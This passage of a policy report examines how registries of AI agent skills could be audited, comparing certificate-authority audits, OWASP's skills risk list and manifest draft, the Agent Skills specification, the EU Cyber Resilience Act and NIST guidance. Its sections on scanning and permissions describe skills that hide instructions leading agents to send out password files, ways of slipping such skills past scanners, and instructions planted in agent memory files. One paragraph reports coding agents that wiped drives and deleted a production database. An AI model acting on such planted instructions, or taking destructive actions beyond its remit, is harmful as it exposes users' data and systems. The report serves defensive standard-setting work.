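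But Entrust had been issuing the faulty certificates for almost six months before Dickson reported them. Hidden instructions in a skill could go unnoticed for longer, because they are harder for a program to detect than a link missing from a certificate.

### Does it matter that the authority pays the auditor?

CrossCert is the clearest example of harm, because the client saved money by shrinking the sample. DigiNotar is harder to interpret. In the 2011 debate, Jean-Marc Desperrier suggested three explanations: the standard let a company with major weaknesses pass, DigiNotar hid something, or PricewaterhouseCoopers did poor work. Outsiders couldn't tell which was right because they had only a short public statement, not the evidence behind it.

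Paid auditors do sometimes report bad news. Symantec's 2015 audit reports listed serious faults. *Entrust considered harmful*, though highly critical of the company, records that Deloitte's annual audit in 2020 found six faulty email certificates. Entrust's staff had noticed the error ten months earlier but hadn't reported it.

Payment therefore seems most harmful when the client also controls what the auditor examines. An authority can also get the scope wrong by accident, as Entrust did when it left six of its root certificates, from which other certificates derive their trust, out of its audits for email certificates. A browser maker could reduce both problems by setting the scope itself and comparing each report with a full list of what the authority operates.

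Auditors also need a reason to be strict when it could lose them a client. Lucas Adamski proposed that Mozilla reject an auditor's reports for six months after a breach at a client it had passed, for a year after a second case, and permanently after a third. This would make auditors more careful, but might also punish good ones for attacks that no yearly audit could foresee. When Schultze asked whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' reports, a Mozilla representative said this was still undecided.

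Audit problems make up a small part of the public record. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla News*, sorted 136 incidents that were open at some point between January and 20 May 2024 and put six under "Audit Delays and Findings". The count of six doesn't measure how many faults auditors found, because the categories describe the type of incident, not who discovered it.

### Why authorities fear browser makers

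A certificate authority can stay in business after a bad audit report, as Symantec did for more than a year, but it can't sell certificates that browsers reject. Public criticism had some effect on Entrust, which agreed to revoke its faulty certificates before any browser maker announced a penalty. But its critics were writing on a site run by a company that could exclude Entrust.

Large authorities are harder to exclude. In 2011 a similar attack hit Comodo, which had about a quarter of the market, and ENISA suggested that it might be too big to remove. Mozilla kept Comodo on its list and noted that the company had reported the attack immediately. Governments can also delay a penalty. The Dutch government arranged for Microsoft to hold back the update that would reject DigiNotar's certificates, to give public services time to switch.

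A cut-off date, as in Entrust's case, makes it easier to exclude a large authority because existing certificates keep working and websites don't fail overnight. According to SSLMate's *Entrust distrust more disruptive than intended*, this method suits an authority that has fallen short but isn't immediately dangerous. Browsers limit certificates to 398 days, so all the old ones eventually expire.

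### Auditing a registry in the same way

The roles translate to agents as follows.

| Role | Websites | Agent extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Operator under audit | Certificate authority | Registry, such as ClawHub or skills.sh |
| Source of common rules | CA/Browser Forum | None yet |
| Auditor | WebTrust or ETSI auditor | None yet |
| Public record | Certificate Transparency logs | No shared log of verdicts |
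| Enforcer | Browser maker | Agent platform, such as Claude Code or ChatGPT |

An auditor could check whether a registry scans every version before listing it, who can override a verdict, how quickly staff act on reports, and whether an intruder could alter the logs. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, so investigators couldn't rely on them.

Sampling makes this practical. Suppose a registry promises to scan every version but fails to do so for 0.3% of its listings. A random sample of *n* listings has a 1 − 0.997ⁿ chance of including at least one failure, which is 59% for 300 listings and 95% for 1,000. These chances are almost the same whether the registry lists 100,000 skills or a million.

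The same sample would probably miss any one particular attack. If six fake Paperclip skills were hidden among a million, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. An audit of the operator can show whether a registry follows its procedures, but not whether its catalogue is free of malicious skills. Even to check the procedures, the auditor has to be able to choose from all the listings, without the kind of limit that CrossCert imposed.

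### Where the comparison fails

A basic certificate confirms only who controls a domain. Google can recognise a false certificate for google.com because it knows it didn't request one. Paperclip's developers could likewise recognise a skill falsely published under their name. But nobody can determine whether a skill is safe in this way, because safety depends on the agent, what it can access and what the user is willing to allow.

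A registry could therefore follow every procedure and still list harmful skills because its scanners were weak. An auditor would also need to test how well the scanners work, for instance by submitting deliberately harmful skills, as Trail of Bits did, and counting how many pass.

Enforcement would also be weaker. A few browser makers could agree on a plan for Symantec, but the 70 or more platforms that use Agent Skills share no policy on which registries to trust. If one platform excluded a registry, that registry could still serve the others. Users can also bypass registries by copying a skill's folder from GitHub. To prevent this, a platform would have to refuse skills without a signed record from an approved registry, except for a company's own skills. Chrome makes a similar exception by letting businesses continue to trust Entrust's certificates on their own computers.

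Some platforms would have to judge themselves, as OpenClaw would with ClawHub. The web has a similar conflict, since Google and Apple both make browsers and issue certificates. But if Google favoured its own authority, Mozilla could still reject it, and that would matter because a public website needs certificates that work in all the major browsers. ClawHub mainly serves OpenClaw's users, so other platforms have much less power over it.

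A cut-off date would also work less well for skills, because they don't expire. If a platform stopped accepting new listings from a registry, users could keep running the old ones for years. The platform would have to pin the old versions and set an expiry date for them too.

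## OWASP's draft manifest and the Agent Skills specification

Extension registries don't yet have common rules like those that certificate authorities agreed with browser makers and now follow, but two organisations have published documents that could supply some. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), the non-profit whose web and mobile standards the App Defense Alliance uses, has written a list of risks in agent skills and proposed a manifest for skills. The Agentic AI Foundation now maintains the Agent Skills specification, which defines the format that more than 70 agent platforms use.

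### From a proposal in March to version 1.0

OWASP (2026) published the first version of its Agentic Skills Top 10 in March, with the security researcher Ken Huang as project lead. The list covers the contents of skills, while other OWASP lists cover language models and the Model Context Protocol. It is separate from the list for agentic applications that OWASP (2025) released in December and from the Agent Control Standard that OWASP (2026) announced in September.

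OWASP's version numbers are out of order. It labelled the March text 1.0, although the same page called the project a proposal. The June edition, OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), is version 0.5. OWASP then published version 1.0 on 17 August, according to *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* by Adversa AI, a security company whose researchers reviewed the text before publication. The project still has "Incubator" status, OWASP's label for young projects, and accepts changes.

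| Number | Risk in version 1.0 | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AST01 | Malicious Skills | A publisher hides an attack in code or prose |
| AST02 | Supply Chain Compromise | An attacker gets in through a registry, a publisher's account or a dependency |
| AST03 | Over-Privileged Skills | A skill has more access than its task needs |
| AST04 | Insecure Metadata | A false name, description or permission list misleads users |
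| AST05 | Untrusted External Instructions | A skill sends the agent to a page whose text can change after review |
| AST06 | Weak Isolation | A skill can reach the whole computer because nothing confines it |
| AST07 | Update Drift | Installed skills miss fixes or take in harmful updates |
| AST08 | Poor Scanning | Scanners pass harmful skills |
| AST09 | No Governance | An organisation doesn't know which skills it runs or who approved them |
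| AST10 | Cross-Platform Reuse | A skill loses its security information when it moves to another platform |

The June edition rated two risks critical, four high and four medium. Version 1.0 has no ratings because OWASP is waiting for its own scoring system, due at the end of 2026. The risk numbers follow a skill's path from author to user, so AST01 isn't necessarily the most urgent.

AST05 has changed the most. In March, and still in version 0.5, it was "Unsafe Deserialization", which covers attacks that run code while the agent's software reads a skill's metadata. The new entry covers skills that fetch live instructions, such as *web-design-guidelines*. OWASP's *Training & Certification Program* uses a third name for AST05 and different names for four other risks. It calls AST07 "Insecure Storage", so an auditor who reports a failure under AST07 has to say which document the number comes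 from.

### Four risks an auditor could test

OWASP's example of excess privilege is a weather assistant that reads the file holding all of an agent's access keys. In a subtler case, a skill is meant only to look things up in a database, but hostile text leads the agent to delete records. The software checks whether the skill may use the database tool, but not what it is using the tool for. The June edition tells platforms to give each skill its own credentials, reject skills that don't declare their permissions, and enforce permission limits while the skill runs. It also recommends comparing a skill's declared permissions with its behaviour in a sealed test, which an outside auditor could do. The other measures are up to the platform, since a skill's author can't stop an agent from sharing its keys.

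Adversa AI has evidence that excess authority causes damage even without an attacker. It catalogued nine publicly documented incidents with AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, including wiped drives and a deleted production database. None involved a malicious skill, and in each case legitimate tools had too much authority and too little containment. An audit of skills wouldn't have prevented these incidents, but limits on the agent's access might have.

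Update drift covers two opposite failures. Some users install a skill and never update it, so they miss security fixes. Others update automatically and receive whatever is released next by the publisher, or by someone who has stolen the publisher's account. OWASP recommends pinning each skill to a digest, checking a signature on every update and, in companies, having a person approve each update. It also recommends turning off "hot reload" on any system in everyday use. This feature lets OpenClaw pick up changed skill files without restarting.

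An auditor could test these controls by changing one file in an installed skill and seeing whether the agent still loads it. A second test would offer the agent an old version with a known fault. It may have a valid signature, so the agent's software has to refuse it because it is out of date.

The evidence in the June entry on update drift is weaker than its advice. Its main figure, 12,812 OpenClaw installations that attackers could exploit, concerns faults in the agent, not in skills. The fake Paperclip skills, which turned malicious in July, are a much better example. OWASP also tells users to subscribe to security advisories from registries, but Adversa AI says no advisory feed for skills exists.

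To check for poor scanning, the auditor tests the scanner. OWASP illustrates the problem with an instruction to retrieve a file "at the path shown above" and send it to "the address below". The instruction contains no suspicious command for a fixed rule to match. Version 1.0 cites a study in which Adversa AI got a malicious skill past all eight open-source scanners it could run. None of the scanners decoded hidden text and then ran all its rules on the result. Trail of Bits got past one scanner by putting 100,000 blank lines before the harmful part, so that the scanner cut the file off before reaching it.

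Adversa AI reports that the same scanners also wrongly flagged between 9% and 62% of legitimate skills, depending on the scanner. The top scanner in one public ranking flagged 1,753 of 4,000, or 44%. Adversa AI helped review the document that cites its study, but anyone can run the scanners to check the results.

A scanner that stops partway through a file may report that it found nothing. Adversa AI therefore recommends three possible results (pass, fail and incomplete) and a record of what the scanner covered. It would count a skill as clean only if the scan covered everything it was supposed to. Auditors could demand such a record from any registry.

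Some of OWASP's evidence on scanning needs checking. The June edition credits NVIDIA's SkillSpector with finding vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills and likely malicious intent in 5.2%. Liu, Wang and colleagues reported the same percentages using their own detector, so the figures probably come from their study. Adversa AI repeats the attribution to SkillSpector.

Lack of governance is a problem within the organisation that uses the skills. OWASP describes a developer who leaves a company while a skill they installed keeps running with their credentials. The remedy is an inventory that lists each skill's name, version, digest, installation date, installer and last scan, plus an approval process, logs and a way to withdraw a skill. An auditor could compare the skills on a sample of computers with the inventory, but would miss skills that run inside online services, where the company has no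 files to inspect.

An auditor hired to examine one skill could therefore cover only part of the list. Excess privilege depends on the platform as well as the skill, update drift depends on how someone installed the skill, poor scanning depends on the registry, and governance depends on the user's employer.

### The Universal Skill Format, field by field

OWASP proposed the Universal Skill Format to deal with AST10. *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* gives the example of a skill labelled as destructive that moves to a platform with no such label, so the warning disappears without anyone noticing. A manifest that every platform understood would preserve the warning. *Universal Skill Format v1.0* consists of a sample manifest, brief reasons for some fields and a short list of validation rules.

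| Field | What an auditor could verify | What rests on the author's word | What the format leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author identity | Whether the named web domain lists the same signing key | The author's name | What to do if the domain and the key disagree, or the key changes |
| File permissions | Which files the skill reads and changes in a test | That it needs no others outside the test | Whether unlisted files are off limits |
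| Network permissions | Which addresses it contacts in a test | Why it needs them | What it may send to an allowed address |
| Risk tier | Whether the tier is plausible for the access requested | The tier | The criteria for each tier |
| Scan status | Whether the same scanner version gives the same result now | That the scan took place on that date | Who records the result, and when it becomes too old |
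| Content digest | Whether a copy matches | Nothing, once the auditor recomputes it | How to compute it |
| Signature | Whether the holder of the key approved the manifest | That nobody else has the key | Exactly which text it covers |

The permissions are the most useful part for an auditor because they turn a vague description into claims that a test can disprove. A list of allowed domains is also much better than a yes or no to network access. But the sample is puzzling because it denies the skill access to the shell, the part of a computer that runs typed commands, yet lists curl, a command-line program, as required software. Steinberger's *Weather* skill has the agent run curl commands, so its manifest would presumably have to include shell access. With that access the skill could run other programs too, and the limit of two forecasting services would hold only if the platform blocked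 every other address.

The sample also forbids the skill from changing three files that hold an agent's identity, memory and standing instructions. Attackers value these files because a harmful instruction there survives the skill's removal. OWASP says the format protects the identity and memory files by default. In the sample, however, the rule is a line in a manifest that the skill's author writes. A hostile author could leave it out, and nothing in the format requires the platform to restore it.

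The manifest defines each risk tier in one word: L0 is safe, L1 low, L2 elevated and L3 destructive. The weather skill might be L0 because it only fetches forecasts, or L2 because it uses the shell. OWASP wants companies to set automatic approval rules by tier, without reviewing each skill. But OWASP also warns, in its entry on metadata, that an author can label a destructive skill L0, and Adversa AI says the tier counts as an untrusted statement by the author. A company could still use the tier by reviewing every high-tier skill and never skipping a review because the tier is low.

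The scan status in the sample records that version 1.4.0 of a Snyk scanner passed the skill on 15 February 2026. Because the scan status is part of the manifest that the author signs, the author has to sign again for every new scan result. Bean's separate signatures would avoid this. The format also has no field for the language model the skill was tested with. Adversa AI points out that a skill approved with one model can be exploitable with a weaker one.

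OWASP's format does not say what to leave out when computing the digest or the signature, which would stop two programs from agreeing on either. According to a comment in the sample, the digest covers the complete skill package, which may include the manifest that contains the digest. The signature covers the manifest but is also a line in it. OMS avoids this problem by leaving its signature file out of the list of digests.

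In a June revision, OWASP recommended that the signature cover SKILL.md and every file the skill declares. It suggested storing the signature in SKILL.md's metadata until skill formats have a proper field for it, which again puts the signature inside a file it is supposed to cover. The signature would also not cover undeclared files, as with the lenient setting in NVIDIA's sample commands. In the same revision, OWASP asked agents to check for revoked keys, versions and publishers whenever they load a skill, but the manifest has no field for where to find that information.

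### What "should" leaves open

The validation rules begin "A compliant manifest SHOULD satisfy". In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, and the draft states no consequence for ignoring a rule. The first rule lists six "required" fields: name, version, description, permissions, risk tier and content digest. The author's identity and the scan status aren't among them. Another rule calls for a signature, but only on skills that go into production. An unscanned skill by an anonymous author could therefore satisfy every rule.

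OWASP doesn't appear to offer a conformance test for the format. Its metadata loss simulator compares two manifests and reports any protection that one of them lacks, for example when a list of allowed domains has become unrestricted network access. This helps when someone moves a skill between platforms, but the simulator examines only the manifests and can't show whether either is accurate. OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* has ten questions that users answer themselves, and it presents the results as educational.

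No organisation seems to certify skills against the list or the format either. OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices* advises skill authors to "Maintain OWASP AST10 compliance" and display trust badges, without saying who decides that a skill complies or who issues the badges. The training programme certifies people. To earn the analyst certificate, a candidate takes four courses, scores at least 80% in an assessment and submits one audit report. The exam costs $49, and the suggested timetable is two weeks. OWASP says the certificate qualifies its holder for security auditing and skill review, but the programme has no equivalent of the supervised audit that AIUC required of Sensiba. The analyst certificate and the most advanced one, for architects, are both abbreviated AST10-SA.

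In March, OWASP set a target of at least two major registries adopting the format. None appears to have done so, and no agent platform appears to enforce its fields. OWASP's own guidance on the fields is inconsistent. The format lists allowed domains under separate headings, the developer guide puts a permission and an address on one line, and a "secure" example in the June edition requests only "outbound network access", the kind of blanket permission the format was meant to replace. Software written to read one of these layouts would probably misread or reject the others.

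### What the Agent Skills specification requires

Agent Skills was already an open standard when OWASP justified its own format by saying that no universal skill format existed. But OWASP was right that no common format carried security information, and the current Agent Skills specification still doesn't.

The Agent Skills specification has six metadata fields. Most of the rules for the two required fields, name and description, concern length and spelling. For instance, a name can have up to 64 characters and must match its folder's name. The optional fields are a licence, a compatibility note, free-form metadata and a list of allowed tools.

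| | Universal Skill Format | Agent Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the skill | Listed as required | Optional, as free-form metadata |
| Files and network | Lists of paths and domains | Optional prose note on network needs |
| Publisher, digest and signature | Separate fields | No dedicated fields |
| Automatic check | None for conformance | Checks metadata and naming |
| Use | No known enforcement | More than 70 platforms |

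The "allowed tools" field lists tools that are "pre-approved to run", such as Git. Despite its name, the field isn't a permission limit, because the specification doesn't forbid the skill to use other tools. On a platform that normally asks the user before running a command, a longer list could mean fewer questions, so a hostile author has a reason to list as many tools as possible. The field is experimental, and support varies between platforms. An auditor should treat the list as the author's request for trust and test what each platform does with it.

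Unlike OWASP's format, Agent Skills has a program that checks whether a skill follows the specification. The program confirms that the metadata is valid and the name follows the rules, but it doesn't check what the instructions do. The fake Paperclip skills could therefore have passed both before and after the attacker added the setup document.

Combining the two formats would take some work because the free-form metadata in Agent Skills accepts only pairs of short text entries, whereas OWASP's permissions are nested lists. Skill authors would have to flatten the lists, and platforms would have to agree on how to read the result. If authors instead added OWASP's fields at the top level, some platforms might ignore the fields they don't recognise, which would remove the protection, as AST10 describes. Others might follow the advice in OWASP's June edition to reject any unexpected field, and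 so reject the skill because it includes security information.

### Who can change the specification

Anthropic controlled Agent Skills until 22 October 2026, when it gave the name, logo, web domain and GitHub organisation to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. David Soria Parra and Mahesh Murag lead the specification's maintainers, who are engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies serving as individuals. Anyone can contribute without joining the foundation.

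Anthropic has proposed a roadmap with versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. All three would help auditors. Without numbered versions, auditors can identify the specification text they used only by its date. It is also unclear how anyone would get a signature field accepted without a formal process. The guidance would be a start on security, but it wouldn't oblige publishers to declare access or platforms to check it. The announcement includes no specific proposal for signatures, digests or permissions. Outside the foundation, OWASP pointed in March to a proposal on OpenClaw's GitHub page for recording where skills come from and what access they need.

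The maintainers are well placed to make security fields effective, since several of their employers also make agents that load skills. A field that ChatGPT, Claude and Google's agents all enforced would matter to most publishers. But the same companies would have to enforce it and handle complaints when a popular skill stopped working, so they have a reason to keep new fields optional.

### A risk list, a format and an audit standard

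OWASP's list identifies possible problems with a weather skill, such as access to files it doesn't need. A manifest format lets the skill's author declare which files it needs. Neither specifies how many test runs to do, which agent to use, or whether reading one undeclared file should mean failure, so two competent auditors could use the same list and manifest and reach opposite conclusions. An audit standard would settle those points, as well as who may carry out the audit, what evidence they must keep and when the result expires.

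Skills have a risk list, now at version 1.0, and two formats, but apparently no audit standard. Platforms use the Agent Skills specification, which has no security fields, and don't appear to enforce OWASP's draft manifest, which has them. LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Skills Top 10* adds 26 controls to the list's ten risks, but presents them as measures that reduce risk, not as tests with defined pass criteria.

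OWASP's existing standard for web applications contains individual requirements that a tester can mark as met or not met, which is why the App Defense Alliance could build an assessment on it. In March, OWASP said the skills project would produce requirements that fit into that standard. If it does, auditors would have tests to start from, but someone else would still have to approve the auditors and persuade agent platforms to act on their results.

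## Government rules: the EU Cyber Resilience Act and NIST's agent work

A law could make a draft such as OWASP's mandatory. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to doing this. It sets security rules for most connected software and hardware that businesses supply in the EU, but it lets the makers of ordinary software assess their own work. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary advice on agents, but the advice barely covers extensions.

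### What the Act covers

The EU adopted the Act in October 2024, a year before Anthropic launched skills, so anyone applying it to skills must work from general definitions. The Act covers a "product with digital elements", which *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines as a software or hardware product, plus any remote processing by its manufacturer that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The Act applies only if the product's expected use includes a connection to a device or network and someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, which can include giving it away.

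Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers software depends partly on where the software runs. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance includes software that users install on their own devices and excludes software they only access over the internet, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The guidance names browser extensions as an example of installed software. An agent plugin that runs on the user's computer is similar enough that it would probably be covered too.

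The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Sources also differ on whether the guidance has been formally adopted. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted it on 27 July, while cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, says it is approved but awaiting formal adoption in every EU language.

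Skills that contain only prose raise a harder problem, because the Act defines software as "computer code". The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that this can mean machine code or source code in a programming language. A skill with a Python script clearly contains code, but a page of English instructions arguably doesn't, even though an agent acts on it. Steinberger's *Weather* falls in between because it includes sample commands. If a court decided that prose isn't software, a prose-only skill with instructions to send away a password file could fall outside the Act.

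### Manufacturers, stewards and distributors

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, which is the person or company that develops a product or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, meet the Act's requirements and keep a list of the product's main components. It must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The manufacturer then uses a "CE" mark to declare that the product complies.

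Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to another person's product and supplies the result commercially can also become its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it affects whether the product meets the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. Chainguard rewrites other people's skills and narrows their permissions, so it might become the manufacturer of some of them, at least for the parts it changed.

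The Act places lighter duties on open-source software "stewards", organisations that give lasting support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keep them viable. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain attacks. The European Commission notes that stewards don't face administrative fines. An individual can't be a steward, and some organisations may not know whether they qualify. According to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a working group whose members include Microsoft, Siemens and Red Hat devoted its first white paper to open questions about the role.

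A distributor, which passes on a product without changing it, must check that the CE mark and required documents are there but doesn't have to test the product. If it has information suggesting that the product breaks the security requirements, the distributor must stop supplying it until someone fixes the problem.

### When the maker can assess its own product

The need for an outside assessor depends on a product's main function.

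| Category | Who assesses the product | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The manufacturer | Anything not listed below |
| Important, class I | The manufacturer if it fully applies recognised European standards, otherwise an outside body | Password managers, browsers, malware scanners |
| Important, class II | An outside body, or a European certification scheme | Firewalls, software that runs containers |
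| Critical | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires it, otherwise as for class II | Smartcards, smart meter gateways |

Manufacturers of open-source products in the two "important" classes can assess their own work if they publish the technical documentation.

Most extensions would fall into the default category. An MCP server that mainly stores passwords could belong to class I, but a weather server that keeps one access key would not, because secondary functions don't count. A commercial skill scanner that customers download might also belong to class I, since it searches for malicious software, and could then face stricter requirements than the skills it scans.

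Self-assessment in class I depends on recognised standards, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) reports that by that summer the EU had not formally recognised any under the Act. The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI have agreed to write about 41. Following a recognised standard is voluntary, but a product that meets one is legally presumed to comply with the Act.

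The rules for outside assessors are stricter than any in the voluntary schemes for apps and agents described earlier. An assessor can't make, supply, buy or use the products it assesses, except products it needs for its own operations or that its staff use privately. It can't sell related consultancy, and the pay of its senior managers and assessment staff can't depend on how many assessments they complete or on the results. The manufacturer still pays for the assessment, just as certificate authorities pay for their own audits.

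The Commission could bring extensions under these rules without a new law by adding them as a category to the "important" list, normally with at least 12 months' notice. One ground for adding a category is that the product's function carries a significant risk of disrupting, controlling or damaging many other products. Extensions that handle passwords or payments for popular agents might meet that test.

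### Which duties already apply

The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a weakness in its product, or of a severe security incident, to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited weakness, or within a month for a severe incident. The duty also covers products already on sale.

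Suppose a company sells an MCP server that customers install, and an attacker takes over the company's account and releases a version that steals passwords. This would be a severe incident because the release introduces malicious code, and the company would also have to inform affected customers. Such a notice could reach people who had already installed the bad version, which removing the fake Paperclip skills from skills.sh could not do. But the publisher of those skills was the attacker, who would have been very unlikely to report them.

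The main duties, including assessment, apply from 11 December 2027. A draft amendment would push back the 2026 deadlines for writing the harmonised standards by two months but leave the Act's own dates unchanged, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The draft sets deadlines of 31 October for the two core standards and the end of December for those covering particular products.

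Since 2 August 2026, a new provision has aligned the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

### A paid server, a free skill and a registry

The EU's definitions give fairly clear answers for some extensions and leave others open.

| Example | Likely result | How settled it is |
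|---|---|---|
| Paid MCP server that the customer installs | Covered, and the seller can usually assess it | Follows closely from the text |
| Paid MCP server that runs only on the seller's computers | Usually outside the Act | The Commission's interpretation |
| Hobbyist's free, open-source skill | Outside the Act | Settled if the hobbyist makes no money from it |
| Paid skill that contains only prose | Unclear | Depends on the meaning of "computer code" |
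| Company registry that only hosts skills | Not a distributor | Settled in principle |
| Company registry that supplies skills as part of its business | Possibly a distributor | Interpretation |

The difference between the two paid servers is awkward, because a customer may not know or care where a server runs, and a harmful server can steal data wherever it runs. A remote server is covered if it supports a product from the same manufacturer, for example a desktop agent that can't do its job without the server.

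The hobbyist can accept donations. The Act treats donations above the cost of the work as a possible sign of commercial activity, but Orrick reports that under the guidance a donation link doesn't show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed costs. Charging for the skill would make the hobbyist a manufacturer. Requiring users to provide personal data could do the same, unless the data was used only to improve security or compatibility.

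While the Cyber Resilience Act was still a proposal, GitHub's *Partnering with EU policymakers to ensure the Cyber Resilience Act works* (2023) warned that the Act might treat code-sharing sites and package managers as distributors. The final text states that hosting products on open repositories doesn't by itself amount to supplying them on the market. The ClawHub registry, which has no paid skills, probably benefits from this. It is less clear whether a directory built into a paid agent, such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, would also benefit, because the extensions help sell the agent.

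If a registry did count as a distributor, a "malicious" verdict from its own scanner could oblige it to stop supplying a covered skill. This duty applies to information the distributor already has, so a registry that never scanned anything would have less to act on. A rule meant to encourage inspection would need to avoid rewarding registries that don't scan.

### The agent as the regulated product

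The Act may affect agents more than extensions. An agent that a company supplies commercially for installation on users' computers is a product with digital elements. Its manufacturer must take care that third-party components don't weaken its security, even if those components are free and outside the Act. This can include checking a component's update history, searching for known vulnerabilities and running extra tests.

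A skill that comes with the agent would probably count as a component, at least if it contains code, but one the user adds later probably wouldn't, because the manufacturer didn't put it there. Even so, the risk assessment must cover any use the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, and a company that gives its agent a command for installing strangers' skills can foresee that people will use it. An authority could therefore ask how the agent limits the damage from a bad skill. No court has tested this reading.

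If an update to a covered product is a substantial modification, the law treats the result as a new product, which may need a new assessment. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that greatly changes where data goes in a way the manufacturer hadn't considered. Correcting a spelling mistake in a weather skill wouldn't qualify, but adding instructions to download an unknown program probably would. This rule is more practical than Anthropic's advice to fully review every update. However, the manufacturer is the first to judge whether its own update qualifies, so the rule works poorly when the manufacturer is dishonest.

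### What NIST has published on agents

NIST now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "AI", because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. It has also renamed its AI centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The term covers AI in general, including today's agents.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) introduced ten principles on 27 October for identifying AI agents and controlling their access. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should step in when the stakes are high. The system should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent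 can't alter.

These measures could limit the harm from a bad extension. If an agent has no access to a user's mail, a weather skill can't make it forward any. But the principles assign an identity only to the agent, not to the skills it loads. A log might show that an agent sent out a password file but not which of its twenty skills caused this, unless the software also recorded that.

Biometric Update's summary mentions skills only as one factor in an agent's risk, and it doesn't mention registries. The principles are part of a larger NIST project, whose first paper, in February, drew more than 600 responses. NIST plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide, and it shares what it learns with standards organisations. The guide could cover extensions, but the project's stated subject is identity and authorisation.

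In the same month, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of powerful agents. It is mainly for organisations that develop or evaluate such agents, though some of it may suit companies that use them. It recommends giving agents only the access they need and, where possible, restricting them to a strict list of permitted network addresses. Either measure would also hinder a malicious skill.

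The document also recommends working with independent outside auditors, but as part of an organisation's preparation for incidents in which an agent does something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. The agencies treat actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed" and therefore don't regard them as the main cause of such an incident. If a skill told an agent to steal passwords, the theft would therefore not count as this kind of incident. It could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which NIST covers in other guidance.

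### Should inspection be compulsory?

The EU argues for compulsory rules because many products have vulnerabilities that their makers don't fix consistently, and because users lack the information to choose secure products. Both problems apply to extensions, whose users often lack the expertise to judge them. Skipping security work saves the publisher time and leaves the user with most of the risk.

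The EU also argues that attackers can use an apparently unimportant product to get into a larger system. This is a good answer to a proposal in a paper for the German industry federation BDI. Dose, Halada and colleagues suggest removing "non-critical" products from the Act, which they expect would greatly reduce the burden on manufacturers while keeping security high. That may be true of a simple household device, but it is less convincing for an extension, because even a weather skill runs with the agent's access.

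The objection about cost is stronger. GitHub asked for an exemption for open-source software that nobody sells, and the final law largely provides one. Without it, people who publish free one-page skills might face risk assessments, technical documentation and years of support duties, and many would stop publishing. Large companies also worry about the cost of small changes. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed revisions to the guidance that make a routine security fix less likely to bring disproportionate paperwork.

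But the exemption puts much of what agents load outside the Act. Every skill on ClawHub is free, including those in the ClawHavoc campaign. Extending the Act to free skills wouldn't stop malicious ones by itself, because criminals would ignore the duty to assess their own work or lie about the result. Compulsory outside inspection would be harder to evade, but it would face the same shortage of assessors as the voluntary schemes. Addleshaw Goddard already advises manufacturers to book outside assessments early because capacity is limited.

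The Act allows, but does not require, the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or other parties assess open-source software against some or all of the Act's requirements. A company that builds the software into its own product could pay for the assessment, or a public authority could, so the software's author would not have to. A programme for skills would still need requirements that cover prose as well as code.

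## What an audit standard would have to specify

A standard for skills could borrow its rules for auditors from two existing international standards, which set out how laboratories should test products and how certifiers should approve them. The rules for the skills themselves have to come from research and from the failures of existing arrangements. Any rule below without a named source is an inference from those cases.

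### The two ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (ISO/IEC 17025, 2017) requires a laboratory to be legally responsible for its work, keep commercial pressure away from its results, and define the competence each job needs before authorising anyone to do it. PJLabs' *LF-56 170252k17 Working Document* (2024), a clause-by-clause summary for assessors, adds that a laboratory must validate any method it invents and compare its results with those of other laboratories. Its reports must identify the item and the method, and state that the results apply only to that item. To declare a pass or fail, the laboratory needs a "decision rule" that states how it allows for uncertainty.

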